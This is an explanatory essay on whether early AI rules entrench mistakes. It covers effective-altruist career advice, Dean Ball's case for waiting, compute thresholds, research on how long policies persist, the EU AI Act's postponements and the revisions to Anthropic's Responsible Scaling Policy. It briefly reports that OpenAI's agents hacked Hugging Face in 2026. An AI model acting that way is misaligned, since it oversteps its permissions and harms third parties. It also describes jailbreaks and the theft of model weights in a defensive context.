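# The risk of locking in premature or poorly designed AI policy

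## What is the worry about premature AI policy, and who has raised it?

AI policy consists of the laws, regulations, technical standards and company rules that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most debate about it concerns what the rules should require, but a smaller debate concerns when to make them. The question of timing has come up repeatedly in advice to people entering the field since at least 2017. Several of the advisers have warned that a premature or badly designed rule can entrench a mistake, displace a better rule or backfire.

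The worry is that governments will settle on the wrong AI law and then be unable to get rid of it. The main writers who have raised it think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they expect governments to matter a great deal in preventing one. They are not opponents of regulation. Most of them write for effective altruism, a movement that studies how people can do the most good with limited money and time.

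### Terms, and two faults that are easy to confuse

A premature policy is a rule that policymakers adopt before they know enough about the technology or the danger to design it well. Lock-in occurs when a rule is hard to change, politically or otherwise, even after people know its faults. Path dependence is the more general pattern in which early choices make some later choices easier and others harder. A low-downside action is a step that helps in many possible futures and does little harm if the assumptions behind it are wrong.

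Prematurity and bad design are separate problems. A rule is premature when nobody yet knows enough to write it well. But a legislature can write a bad rule at any time, by ignoring what experts already know or by giving enforcement to an agency without the staff for it. Waiting helps only with missing knowledge, while the remedy for a careless definition is better drafting. Lock-in makes both problems more harmful, since a mistake that a legislature can repeal next month does little damage. It also preserves good rules, which is why some of the same people who warn about path dependence give it as a reason to get involved early.

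*Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives an example of lock-in from the organization's own history. When it was new, 80,000 Hours promoted "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate, and got some easy publicity for the idea. It later issued several statements that most people should not do this, but many readers went on believing it was the top recommendation. Journalists drew on older articles, the stated view attracted people who already shared it, and people generally find it hard to abandon a strategy once they have one. The example doesn't involve legislation, so it supports the warning about law only by analogy. However, 80,000 Hours also suggests that policy and strategy for very powerful AI may be the riskiest field it recommends, because people dispute the field's legitimacy,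 success is hard to measure, and the work involves coordinating groups with conflicting interests.

The article also borrows an argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose ten people each estimate the value of an initiative that would do harm. Even if their average estimate is correct, some will guess too high, and if everyone acts on their own judgement, the initiative goes ahead as soon as the most optimistic person thinks it is worthwhile. This argument fits policy proposals better than laws, because one enthusiastic adviser can put a draft in front of a legislator, but many people have to agree before it passes.

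### Ignorance as a reason to wait

The fullest early statement of the warning is Carrick Flynn's forum post *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (September 2017). Flynn was the main recruiter at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and managed its AI strategy programme, but he wrote in a personal capacity. He reported a "wide consensus" in the community, which he shared, that apart from a few robust recommendations, it was important not to act or propose concrete policy prematurely.

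Flynn's reasoning starts from how little anyone knew about which direction to push policy. He thought it unclear whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, or whether there should be a national AI laboratory or strict liability for accidents. He also distrusted the usual rules of thumb. He had heard thoughtful people make at least minimally plausible arguments that openness, antitrust law and government regulation might be bad in this area, and that invasive surveillance and greater corporate concentration might be good, though he stressed that they were exploring possibilities, not defending settled positions. He also pointed to path dependence, since it is difficult to pass a law that is the exact opposite of one you have just lobbied for, and much easier to start an arms race than to stop it. If you can't tell whether a policy would help or hurt,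 and you expect it to be hard to reverse, you have a decent reason to hold off.

Flynn allowed three exceptions: governments could fund safety research, commit to a principle that AI should serve the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added a fourth, funding joint research projects between governments, in fairly neutral countries and with open membership. One reviewer of the draft flagged the list as potentially controversial. Another, Miles Brundage, pointed out that agreeing that arms races are probably bad does not settle how to avoid them, and that a big new joint project might leak information and politicise the issue. The recommendations look robust largely because they are so general, and the uncertainty returns once somebody turns "avoid an arms race" into a programme with a budget and a site.

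Flynn therefore wanted the few people with a talent for "disentanglement research", his term for turning muddled questions into ones that others can study, to get in touch at once. He told most other readers that they would find it hard to contribute directly for now. He advised them to build skills, seek positions of influence, especially in the US federal government, and be ready to mobilise quickly, because the period for useful action might be very short. This plan works only if it becomes clear in time what to do. At least one commenter immediately objected that delay has drawbacks too.

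The post is limited evidence of what the field believed. The consensus it describes is one well-placed person's impression of his own community. Flynn thanked twelve people, including Holden Karnofsky, for comments on drafts, but warned readers not to take any of them as endorsing the contents. The post is now labeled "No longer endorsed", with no explanation of which part of the argument Flynn gave up.

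### Sticky governments and low-downside steps

Karnofsky made the case in his own name in *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, published in early 2023, when he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. His caution shows mostly in what he didn't recommend. He encouraged people to advise governments, but said that he would not have many tangible recommendations for governments "quite yet" and expected to have more once standards and monitoring were better developed. He thought it valuable for someone to work out which policies governments could enact, but hesitated to recommend this as an ordinary career because he thought that it, like writing safety standards, suited only people who need very little guidance.

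In a follow-up essay in February 2023, Karnofsky explained why he was nervous about most of the ways governments might get involved in developing or regulating AI at that time. He thought people still knew very little about what the key future situations would look like. He also called governments "stickier" than companies, meaning that they have a much harder time getting rid of rules and processes that no longer make sense. Finally, he thought governments focused too much on developing powerful AI before rival countries did, and too little on the danger AI could pose to everyone.

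These reasons do not all support waiting in the same way. Ignorance shrinks as the technology develops, so it favours delay. The difficulty of reversing policy stays roughly constant, and it makes any error more harmful, whether made early or late. The leaning towards competition is a worry about motive, since a government focused on competing could write a harmful policy even with excellent information. This worry also widens the meaning of "premature" to cover rushed subsidies as well as rushed restrictions. Karnofsky's first suggestion to governments was to avoid premature actions, including an increase in research on making AI more capable.

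He still recommended a number of steps to governments:

- hire and train staff who understand the most serious risks and can weigh caution against competition;
- gather intelligence on how advanced AI is in other countries, partly to avoid racing out of unfounded fear;
- fund research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, through agencies such as the National Science Foundation;
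- keep options open for monitoring and regulation later;
- build relationships with leading researchers and AI organisations before a crisis;
- encourage, and perhaps even enforce, strong information security at key AI companies.

He also advised voters to keep terrible people out of power. Most of the list adds knowledge or capacity without fixing a rule in place. Enforced security is regulation, however, and its inclusion suggests that Karnofsky did not object to binding rules where the need seemed clear under many possible futures. A measure labeled "low-downside" may also still carry risks. Better intelligence about a rival's progress might calm a government, as he hoped, or feed the race he wanted to avoid.

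By January 2024, Karnofsky's emphasis had shifted. He wrote in *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* that it was becoming easier to point to concrete ways to help, and many of the jobs he listed served one plan. Teams would develop tests of what AI systems can do, such as whether a model can give detailed instructions for building a biological weapon. Regulation, industry standards or voluntary action would make these tests common practice. If a test revealed a risk, safeguards would be required, and if nobody could train or deploy a system safely, regulation or some other force would stop the work. Eventually an international regime would enforce all this, though he thought far weaker arrangements could still help a lot.

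Karnofsky's change of view is real but easy to overstate, because he had already sketched standards and monitoring in the 2023 jobs essay, with companies making commitments first and governments writing similar principles into regulation later. Over the following year, he became more confident that people could start building such a system. Starting with companies also addresses part of his own worry about stickiness, because company policies are easier to revise than statutes. He called company self-enforcement a good start for iterating but not good enough in the long run. Rules of this kind, which require a given safeguard if a model reaches a given capability, are now known as if-then commitments. Karnofsky also disclosed in the 2024 post that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the AI companies whose jobs he was advertising, and has a financial interest through her in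 both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### From missing ideas to mistakes that last

80,000 Hours has brought the warning to the most job-seekers, and its advice shows most clearly how the emphasis changed. It is not fully independent of Karnofsky and Flynn. Open Philanthropy was its largest funder while Karnofsky helped to run the foundation, and 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) thanks Flynn for useful conversations and comments. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were unconnected.

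That article, which the organisation revised in July 2023, uses path dependence as an argument for joining government. It suggests that the most valuable contributions may come from people who spot "policy traps" early, because by the time the traps are obvious it is often too late. It borrows the idea of a critical juncture from political science, meaning a moment when path dependence sets in and a country may lock itself into a bad course or out of a good one. The article concedes that AI may offer no such moments, or none that an individual official can affect. It also reports that federal employees rarely took credit for remarkably good outcomes and more often thought they had helped by stopping unintentionally harmful policies. If the same holds for AI, concern about bad rules is a reason to be in government when someone drafts them. The evidence is thin because it consists of officials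 describing their own careers.

In its broader review of careers in AI governance, first published in June 2023, 80,000 Hours advises people early in their careers to acquire skills, networks and credentials before aiming for a particular high-impact job, and to avoid hard-to-reverse actions. But it also complained that few concrete proposals were ready for adoption, and called for more of them. Six years earlier, Flynn had asked most people to hold off until research had clarified what to do.

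By August 2024, 80,000 Hours thought that shortage had eased. Its *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* moved governance above technical safety research, to the top of its career ranking, and described AI policy as a field with "lots of concrete ideas". Ideas under debate included testing standards, rules on legal liability, controls on computing power, and "safety cases", in which a company argues that a model is safe before deploying it. These ideas could still be wrong, but it was no longer accurate to say that nobody knew what to propose. The organisation mentioned growing industry resistance as one reason the field might need more advocates.

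80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, from November 2025, describes a policy window as a limited period in which a government is willing and able to act on an issue. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which vastly expanded surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, whereas restrictions on cigarette advertising came nine years after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer. Because policy windows are hard to predict, the article advises readers to build expertise and connections beforehand. It suggests that those who expect the key decisions within three to five years choose shorter degrees and fellowships that lead quickly to policy work. Such preparation also offers some protection against badly drafted laws, since six weeks is very little time to design one from nothing.

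80,000 Hours' current review of government careers, *AI policy in the US government*, still has a section on doing harm, but the list has changed a lot since 2023.

| Way of doing harm | 2023 review | Current review |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting one policy at the expense of a better one | Listed | Dropped |
| Raising international tension by the way one talks about AI risk | Listed | Dropped |
| Enacting a policy that has the opposite of its intended effect | Listed | Dropped |
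| Setting precedents that dangerous actors could exploit | Listed | Dropped |
| Funding AI projects that turn out to be dangerous | Listed | Dropped |
| Suggesting that the risks are lower, or better managed, than they are | Listed | Kept |
| Suppressing very beneficial technology | Listed | Kept |
| Tying AI safety to one ideological camp | Not in the list, though the review warned that advocacy can polarise opinion | Added |

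The dropped items include the three closest to the worry about premature policy: displacing a better policy, producing the opposite effect and setting a precedent that others can exploit. The current review also omits the general advice to avoid hard-to-reverse actions. These omissions are not good evidence of a retraction, because the 2023 review covered the whole field, including research, advocacy and work at companies, while the current one covers only US government jobs and is shorter throughout. The current review still lists a higher risk of accidental harm among the drawbacks of government work, and it opens with a new example of regulation that fell short.

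80,000 Hours gives the example of the opioid epidemic. Voters in the 2010s broadly supported federal action, and Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018. The laws had some good provisions, but deaths kept rising through 2022, in part because the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegally produced fentanyl was driving the increase. 80,000 Hours concludes that the regulation that seems most obvious today may not address the AI risks of next year or the next decade. The example supports that conclusion because the threat changed, but it doesn't show that Congress acted too early. An earlier law aimed at prescriptions might even have done more good. The example also doesn't show lock-in, since nothing in the account suggests that the two laws prevented a better response to fentanyl.

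The same review lists windows of opportunity that close quickly as a reason to be in government, and says implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than coming up with good ideas, whereas Flynn had said the bottleneck was research. It keeps only one part of the older caution, the claim that a government's harmful policy is far harder to undo than a think tank's bad report or a company's practices. 80,000 Hours attributes this to the government's slowness and resistance to change, but cites no harmful rule that survived for that reason. Karnofsky had also given his own judgement that governments are resistant to change, without evidence of how long bad rules last.

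## How can an early rule do lasting damage, and what does the record show?

The difficulty of timing rules for a new technology was recognized before the debate about AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology's course, but they cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

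The dilemma concerns technologies that become harder to change as they age, and on its own it warns against acting late as much as against acting early. The case against premature AI policy therefore needs a second claim, that rules also become harder to change. The right timing then depends largely on which happens faster. A legislature should regulate early and correct its mistakes if it can fix a poor rule within a year but can't rein in an established industry, and it should wait if the rule will last for decades while the industry stays manageable.

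*Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) gives a political reason to expect that the AI industry will quickly become hard to regulate. Regulators learn about a technology's harms mostly by watching people use it, so they can't learn much unless the industry grows. But a growing industry gains money, employees and public sympathy, which it can use to block regulation. By the time regulators know which rule is best, they may be unable to pass it. Callander points to the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US election cycle. He suggests that legislatures should decide early which agency will have authority over AI, even if nobody yet knows what the agency should require. His argument is theoretical, and he doesn't estimate how fast the learning or the lobbying proceeds.

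### Dean Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball has made one of the fullest recent cases for waiting, though he doesn't think AI is harmless and puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or higher. He spent five months in the White House in 2025 as the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, as he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Many of the disputed rules would bind OpenAI, but he made the arguments below before joining.

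The first version is *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a 2024 essay in Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He argued that California should not yet pass SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, because nobody had clearly demonstrated those risks. In his view, anyone who thinks waiting would leave it too late to act has to believe three things: that models will jump from nearly harmless to catastrophic, that the dangerous ones will be uncontrolled, and that policymakers will stay indifferent for the 6 to 18 months in which this happens. Ball found the first the most plausible. He rejected the third because the US government had taken radical control of daily life within weeks during the pandemic. If evidence of danger appeared, he expected a better bill, from Congress rather than a state.

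The third condition is too demanding, because governments can be slow even when they are alarmed. The European Commission asked for technical standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023, and the first one came out in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. That is more than twice Ball's longest estimate of the time available. His second point is also less convincing now. He was reassured by OpenAI's growing record of catching misuse of its models, but in 2026 OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, mentions the incident among the reasons for Europe's renewed push for global rules. It makes developers' control of their own models look less secure, though it was not the kind of catastrophe Ball had in mind.

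Ball put more weight on lock-in when he spoke to 80,000 Hours in September 2025. "Regulation invites path dependency," he said, giving the example of open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Wide access to such models might stop a few companies from gaining overwhelming power, in which case a law suppressing them would help create the world lawmakers feared. Open-source AI might also turn out to be terrible, and Ball thinks nobody knows yet. He sees the same uncertainty in continual learning, the ability of a model to pick up new skills while in use. If developers achieve it by giving models a much longer working memory, governance need not change much. If models instead rewrite their own parameters during use, the risks are quite different. Ball doesn't want lawmakers to commit to either assumption.

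Wiblin, the interviewer, summed up these fears in his notes on the episode, writing that early regulation could address the wrong problem, with the wrong tools, through the wrong institutions. But he also pushed back. He argued that if governments wait until the danger is visible, they may act too late, because it takes time to put rules and the people to enforce them in place. Passing a rule somewhat early lets officials see how it works and improve it each year, much as a technology company releases a product and then fixes it. He added that the clarity Ball is waiting for may never come, since AI will keep changing. Wiblin also compared Ball to a doctor who would choose one treatment for himself and recommend another to his patients, suggesting that it may be irresponsible for someone with a considered guess about the future to leave it out of his advice.

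Ball answered that democratic governments should be mostly reactive and that he distrusts his own intuitions. He thinks being 60% or 70% sure of a forecast is not enough to recommend a policy that affects millions of people. He made an exception for well-defined threats. For example, quantum computers would break existing encryption, and the US government has already set standards for replacing it.

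Wiblin's point about learning from early rules is a good one if legislators go back and revise them. Ball's history suggests that the period of ignorance can be short. About a month after the last amendments to SB 1047, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Ball concluded that the risks might be close, and by 2025 he supported a narrower successor bill, SB 53. He noted that the delay had done little harm, since no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. Still, anyone who had treated his 2024 advice as settled for several years would have been wrong within weeks.

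### How the damage happens

Compute thresholds are the clearest example of a measure that can go out of date. Legislators want to bind only the most dangerous models, but danger is hard to measure, so they count the arithmetic operations used in training. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26.

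Dickinson and Frazier warn in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025) that a threshold meant for a few giant models will end up catching many more. Leicht points out in *A Moving Target* (July 2025) that a count of training operations also misses a method developers had begun using to improve models, which is to use more computation when people run them. Ball expects that "we'll kick ourselves" for having used such thresholds. Article 51 does, however, let the Commission update the EU's figure without a new law.

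Beyond his objection to thresholds, Leicht thinks EU lawmakers kept writing rules for the AI of the day, only for the technology to change, and he doubts that anyone can tell in time which technical approach will last. Chips can serve many purposes, so watching who buys them gives little warning, and effects on jobs or growth may show up only after a sudden jump in ability. He thinks the tests available to trigger if-then rules are either too vague or too easy to game. He concludes that governments don't know enough for comprehensive regulation, though he supports transparency rules and opposed a US proposal to ban state AI laws. His argument is also a problem for people who want to wait, because it implies that certainty may come too late to be useful.

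A rule can also outlast its usefulness because people have adapted to it. Dickinson and Frazier argue that a new statute changes business models and creates a compliance industry with an interest in keeping it. They cite California's flammability rule for furniture, which manufacturers across the country followed and which spread potentially toxic flame retardants into homes. California adopted the rule in 1975 and replaced it in 2013, after the *Chicago Tribune* had reported that makers of flame retardants were financing a campaign against change. This is a strong example of lock-in because a harmful rule lasted almost four decades and a group with money at stake defended it.

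Ball has a similar fear about AI. He worries that professions that want to keep AI out of their work might use a regulator that was set up to prevent catastrophes. He mentions laws in Nevada and Illinois that stop chatbots from providing mental health services. But those states passed their laws without any such regulator, so the example shows that professions will lobby against AI, but not that a safety agency would make them more successful.

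An early rule can also erode political support for later ones. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) argues that rules aimed at future dangers impose paperwork and limits right away, while nobody feels the benefit for years. Leicht thought the AI Act had used up a lot of goodwill in Europe, and that the fight over SB 1047 had left behind opponents who knew each other and would be more effective next time. But California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and Ball described the debate over it as far less heated. Political will seems to have recovered within a year, at least for a more modest bill.

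Leicht also worried about credibility. Some advocates had used AI-designed pathogens to make the risk vivid, and he reports that they lost standing when later evidence suggested that the models of the time posed limited biological risk. He names no officials who stopped listening, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. The effect may also fade as models become more capable. Leicht's 2024 list of dangers that did not yet exist included large-scale cyberattacks, and by November 2026 the signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, said that the latest models had acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities. This loss of credibility comes from the campaign for a rule, so advocates can suffer it even if the rule never passes.

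A rule can also create false assurance. Dickinson and Frazier argue that a government that demands audits but has nobody able to read them gets the appearance of oversight without the substance. Their example is the environmental impact statement that US law requires for many federal projects, which may cost $250,000 to $2 million. They quote the Government Accountability Office as finding little information on the costs and benefits of the process. This gap is a good reason to evaluate impact statements, but it doesn't show that they fail. The open letter gives an example closer to AI. Its signatories complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check. They see this as a reason to enforce the Act fully, whereas Dickinson and Frazier would prefer to leave most AI harms to the courts.

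### How long policies last

Examples such as the furniture rule can't show how common lock-in is, because writers choose them for being bad. The economist Zachary Freitas-Groff systematically traced more than 800 state policies that were put to close referendums in the United States since 1900, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). His main comparison covers votes within 2.5 percentage points of the passing threshold. Luck largely decides votes that close, so the policies that barely passed should resemble the ones that barely failed. If the first group is much more likely to be in force decades later, passage itself is probably the reason.

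Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. The pattern held across policy topics and political leanings, and smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums showed a similar pattern.

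This supports Karnofsky's view that governments are slow to drop rules, but not the usual explanation, which is that compliance industries and agencies keep rules in place. If that were so, policies should build up support over time, and Freitas-Groff found no sign that they do. Inattention best fits his data. A referendum happens when interest in an issue is unusually high, and afterwards people move on. Policies that affected more people directly, or that had received more news coverage before the vote, were less persistent. AI is getting a lot of attention, so AI rules may be easier to revise than the average suggests, at least for now. Obscure technical provisions are better candidates for lock-in than the headline parts of a law.

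The study has clear limits as evidence about AI policy. Most of the policies had nothing to do with technology, and Freitas-Groff had few observations on any single subject. He counted a policy as in force if some version of it was, so even a heavily amended law could count. Bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, which suggests that persistence is lower where legislators can bargain over the details.

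Freitas-Groff also did not measure whether the policies worked, and a record of which rules are in force doesn't show whether they survived because they worked or despite failing. Proposals that narrowly passed should have been about as good to begin with as those that narrowly failed, yet their fates differed for a century. This rules out the simplest reassuring explanation, that good policies eventually win and bad ones disappear. Voters may have kept the policies that passed because they saw them working, but Freitas-Groff found no evidence that people changed their minds about a policy after it passed. So the study shows that many rules survive for reasons other than merit. To show that *bad* rules survive, researchers would also have to establish that a rule was failing and that lawmakers knew it, which so far they have done only for single cases like furniture.

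The same numbers are also evidence against delay. About 60% of the policies that narrowly lost were still not in force a hundred years later, so the absence of a good rule can last for generations, just as a mistaken rule can.

### Europe's AI Act and the American order

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. The draft sorted AI systems by use, banning some uses and placing duties on "high-risk" ones. During negotiations, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Leicht describes this chapter, including its compute threshold, as a last-minute addition. The final text appeared in July 2024.

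Companies were supposed to be able to show compliance with the high-risk rules by following technical standards, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

| Part of the AI Act | In the 2021 draft? | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
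|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Yes | February 2025 | In force; further bans apply from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | No | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | In force, with fines available |
| High-risk systems used on their own, such as in lending | Yes | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | Yes | August 2027 | Postponed to August 2028 |

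The EU therefore took about eight months to change a law that had taken three years to make. That is quick for a law that was supposed to be hard to change, though the amendment mostly changed dates. Fazlioglu, a researcher at the privacy professionals' association IAPP, observes that the Act's overall structure and risk-based approach remain intact. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, sees that surviving framework as an entrenched mistake. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and the changes are "more cosmetic than real". Others wanted no delay at all. Peter Norwood of the advocacy group Finance Watch, who sees the postponed rules as protection that people need now, told Euronews (2025) that under the proposals a biased model could deny someone a loan without the person's knowledge.

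Neither can cite results yet, because most of the high-risk duties have never applied. This makes the Act poor evidence that failing rules survive. It does suggest that lawmakers find it much easier to postpone a rule than to reconsider its design. The underlying problem remains, since the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards as of October 2026.

The hastily added chapter has fared better than the older, more carefully prepared rules, which are still on hold. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By November it was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and what the companies had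 changed in response. It is too soon to know whether these powers will make anyone safer. But if legislators had waited in 2023 until they understood general-purpose models properly, the Commission would probably not have had them when the incidents happened.

The American order was much less durable. President Biden signed it in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Its reporting duties for AI developers relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president wide powers over industry, rather than a new law from Congress. A president can undo a rule that a predecessor made alone, while the EU needed its Parliament and member governments to agree before it could move a date. We can learn little from the order's end about whether it was working, because it was revoked after a change of president, not an evaluation. But its end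 does show that how hard a rule is to remove depends heavily on its legal form, and that a rule can also be too easy to remove.

The order's figure of 10^26 operations outlasted it, reappearing in SB 1047 and then in SB 53, despite what Ball called his "best efforts" to keep a compute threshold out of the later bill.

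## Do commitments that apply only once a danger appears avoid the problem?

A rule can depend on what a model can do instead of on how much computation went into training it. Karnofsky argued for such rules in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. In his version of an if-then commitment, a developer whose safeguards are not ready must delay releasing, or even building, the model. As in his earlier plans, companies would adopt such commitments first, and regulators would draw on what worked.

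Conditional commitments appeal to people worried about premature policy because people can agree on the rule without agreeing on when the danger will arrive. Those who expect dangerous models next year can expect safeguards then, while those who think such models are decades away can expect the rule to require little more than some testing in the meantime.

### A novice with a capable adviser

Karnofsky's main example is a model that can guide a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. He imagined a malicious person with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model reaches the "tripwire" if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of producing and releasing the weapon. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from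 getting such help. The developer must also keep terrorists from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even store it, and would probably have to pause development once it saw that a model was approaching the tripwire.

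It is hard to tell whether a model has reached the tripwire. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would have novices try to build and release a real weapon. Researchers can set similar laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen, but such trials are slow and expensive, so most testers ask the model questions about biology or chemistry instead. Answering questions is easier than guiding someone through building a weapon, so a model that does badly is probably safe, but one that does well isn't necessarily dangerous.

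Karnofsky also considered what should happen if rivals make no such promise, since a careful company that stops may let a reckless one take the lead. He suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, which would free a company from its commitments if someone who wasn't complying was close to building more capable models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and worked with him on the idea of RSPs in 2023, proposed stricter terms. The company would first have to exhaust its other options, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would then have to tell its staff, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe. An escape clause makes companies more willing to commit, but the commitment is then weakest when competition is most intense, which is when outsiders most need to rely on it.

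In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (December 2024), Karnofsky defended starting before the science was ready. He thought a mature understanding of AI risk could take decades, and it did not look sensible to him to halt AI or leave it unrestricted for that long. He argued that companies should treat their first commitments like a first product, releasing something rough and improving it with use. He doubted governments could do the same, because every change to a statute means a new political battle, and even giving an agency the power to revise the rules is hard to reverse. He suggested that lawmakers require companies to publish their risk practices but let the companies decide the details, set up expert institutes with limited powers, or give courts broad guidance on lawsuits over AI harms.

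### What happened at Anthropic

Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023. It defined "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, with stricter safeguards for more capable models, and committed the company to pausing if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, and he led the rewrite that became version 3 on 24 February 2026. In a post that day, he explained what he thought had gone right and wrong. He is not a neutral witness, because he works for the company and is married to its president, and he used the failures he described to argue for loosening the policy. But he was criticising a design he had helped to create, and other sources support some of what he reported.

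The clearest success was in stopping misuse. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models resist "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, better than they would have without something like the RSP, at least for requests connected with chemical and biological weapons. This took work from many busy teams, including the engineers who ran the filters and the staff who handled customers' complaints about them. The policy gave them all the same public goal. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. The policy also spread. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

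The RSP had mixed effects on Anthropic's security. It led the company to expand its security work and limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes model weights harder to steal. Karnofsky worries that this focus drew effort away from duller improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether the ASL-3 standard covered theft by sophisticated employees. Anthropic settled the question on 14 May 2025, the same month it put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect, by amending a footnote to exclude such employees.

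Karnofsky's account of the later thresholds is more damaging to the idea of if-then commitments. Anthropic had never fully defined the safeguards for ASL-4 and above, but people generally took them to include protecting the weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have done the company great harm. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result.

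One decision from that month shows how much room there was for such pressure. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, one of the thresholds in force at the time. It admitted that this was getting harder to rule out, and that doing so relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. The company was judging its own model on unclear evidence, though nothing suggests that it reached the wrong answer.

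Anthropic's approach had two separate faults. It was premature, because Anthropic chose the safeguards by asking what would make the risk low, before anyone knew whether they were achievable. It was also badly designed, whatever its timing, because it let the company that would bear the cost decide whether the threshold had been crossed. An independent regulator could fix the second fault but not the first.

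The evidence was unclear even where testing had gone furthest. Anthropic began using the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of helping weapon-makers was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort, including a large randomised trial, Karnofsky said there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He called this gap the "grey zone". Anthropic (2026) gave a similar account in its announcement of version 3. Its models passed most of the quick tests, which proved little, and more powerful models were available by the time laboratory studies finished.

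Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but when it was unclear whether a model had crossed one, Anthropic had no strong case to show them. The uncertainty was much less of a problem for the safeguards. ASL-3 was practical to implement, so Anthropic applied it as a precaution without first determining whether it was required. If-then commitments can work with a vague threshold when the required response is manageable, but not when it means stopping work for years.

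### The new version

Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready, subject to an escape clause | No such commitment, though Anthropic remains free to pause |
| ASL-3 safeguards on chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
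| Protecting weights from state-level attackers | A company commitment for later thresholds | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards, largely undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |
| Assessing overall risk | No regular company-wide report | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some unreleased models |

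Karnofsky thinks goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and expects staff to keep working towards a public target because missing it would be embarrassing. The early results are modest but encouraging. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule. But Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic picks the goals and largely assesses its own progress.

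He also expected the company to find it easier to be honest about risk once an unwelcome finding no longer triggered a pause. A test of this came in November 2026. The new policy has a threshold for AI that doubles how fast AI capabilities improve, and reaching it commits Anthropic to pursue goals in its Roadmap, not to stop. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company announced in a filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on its rate of progress and expectations for future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

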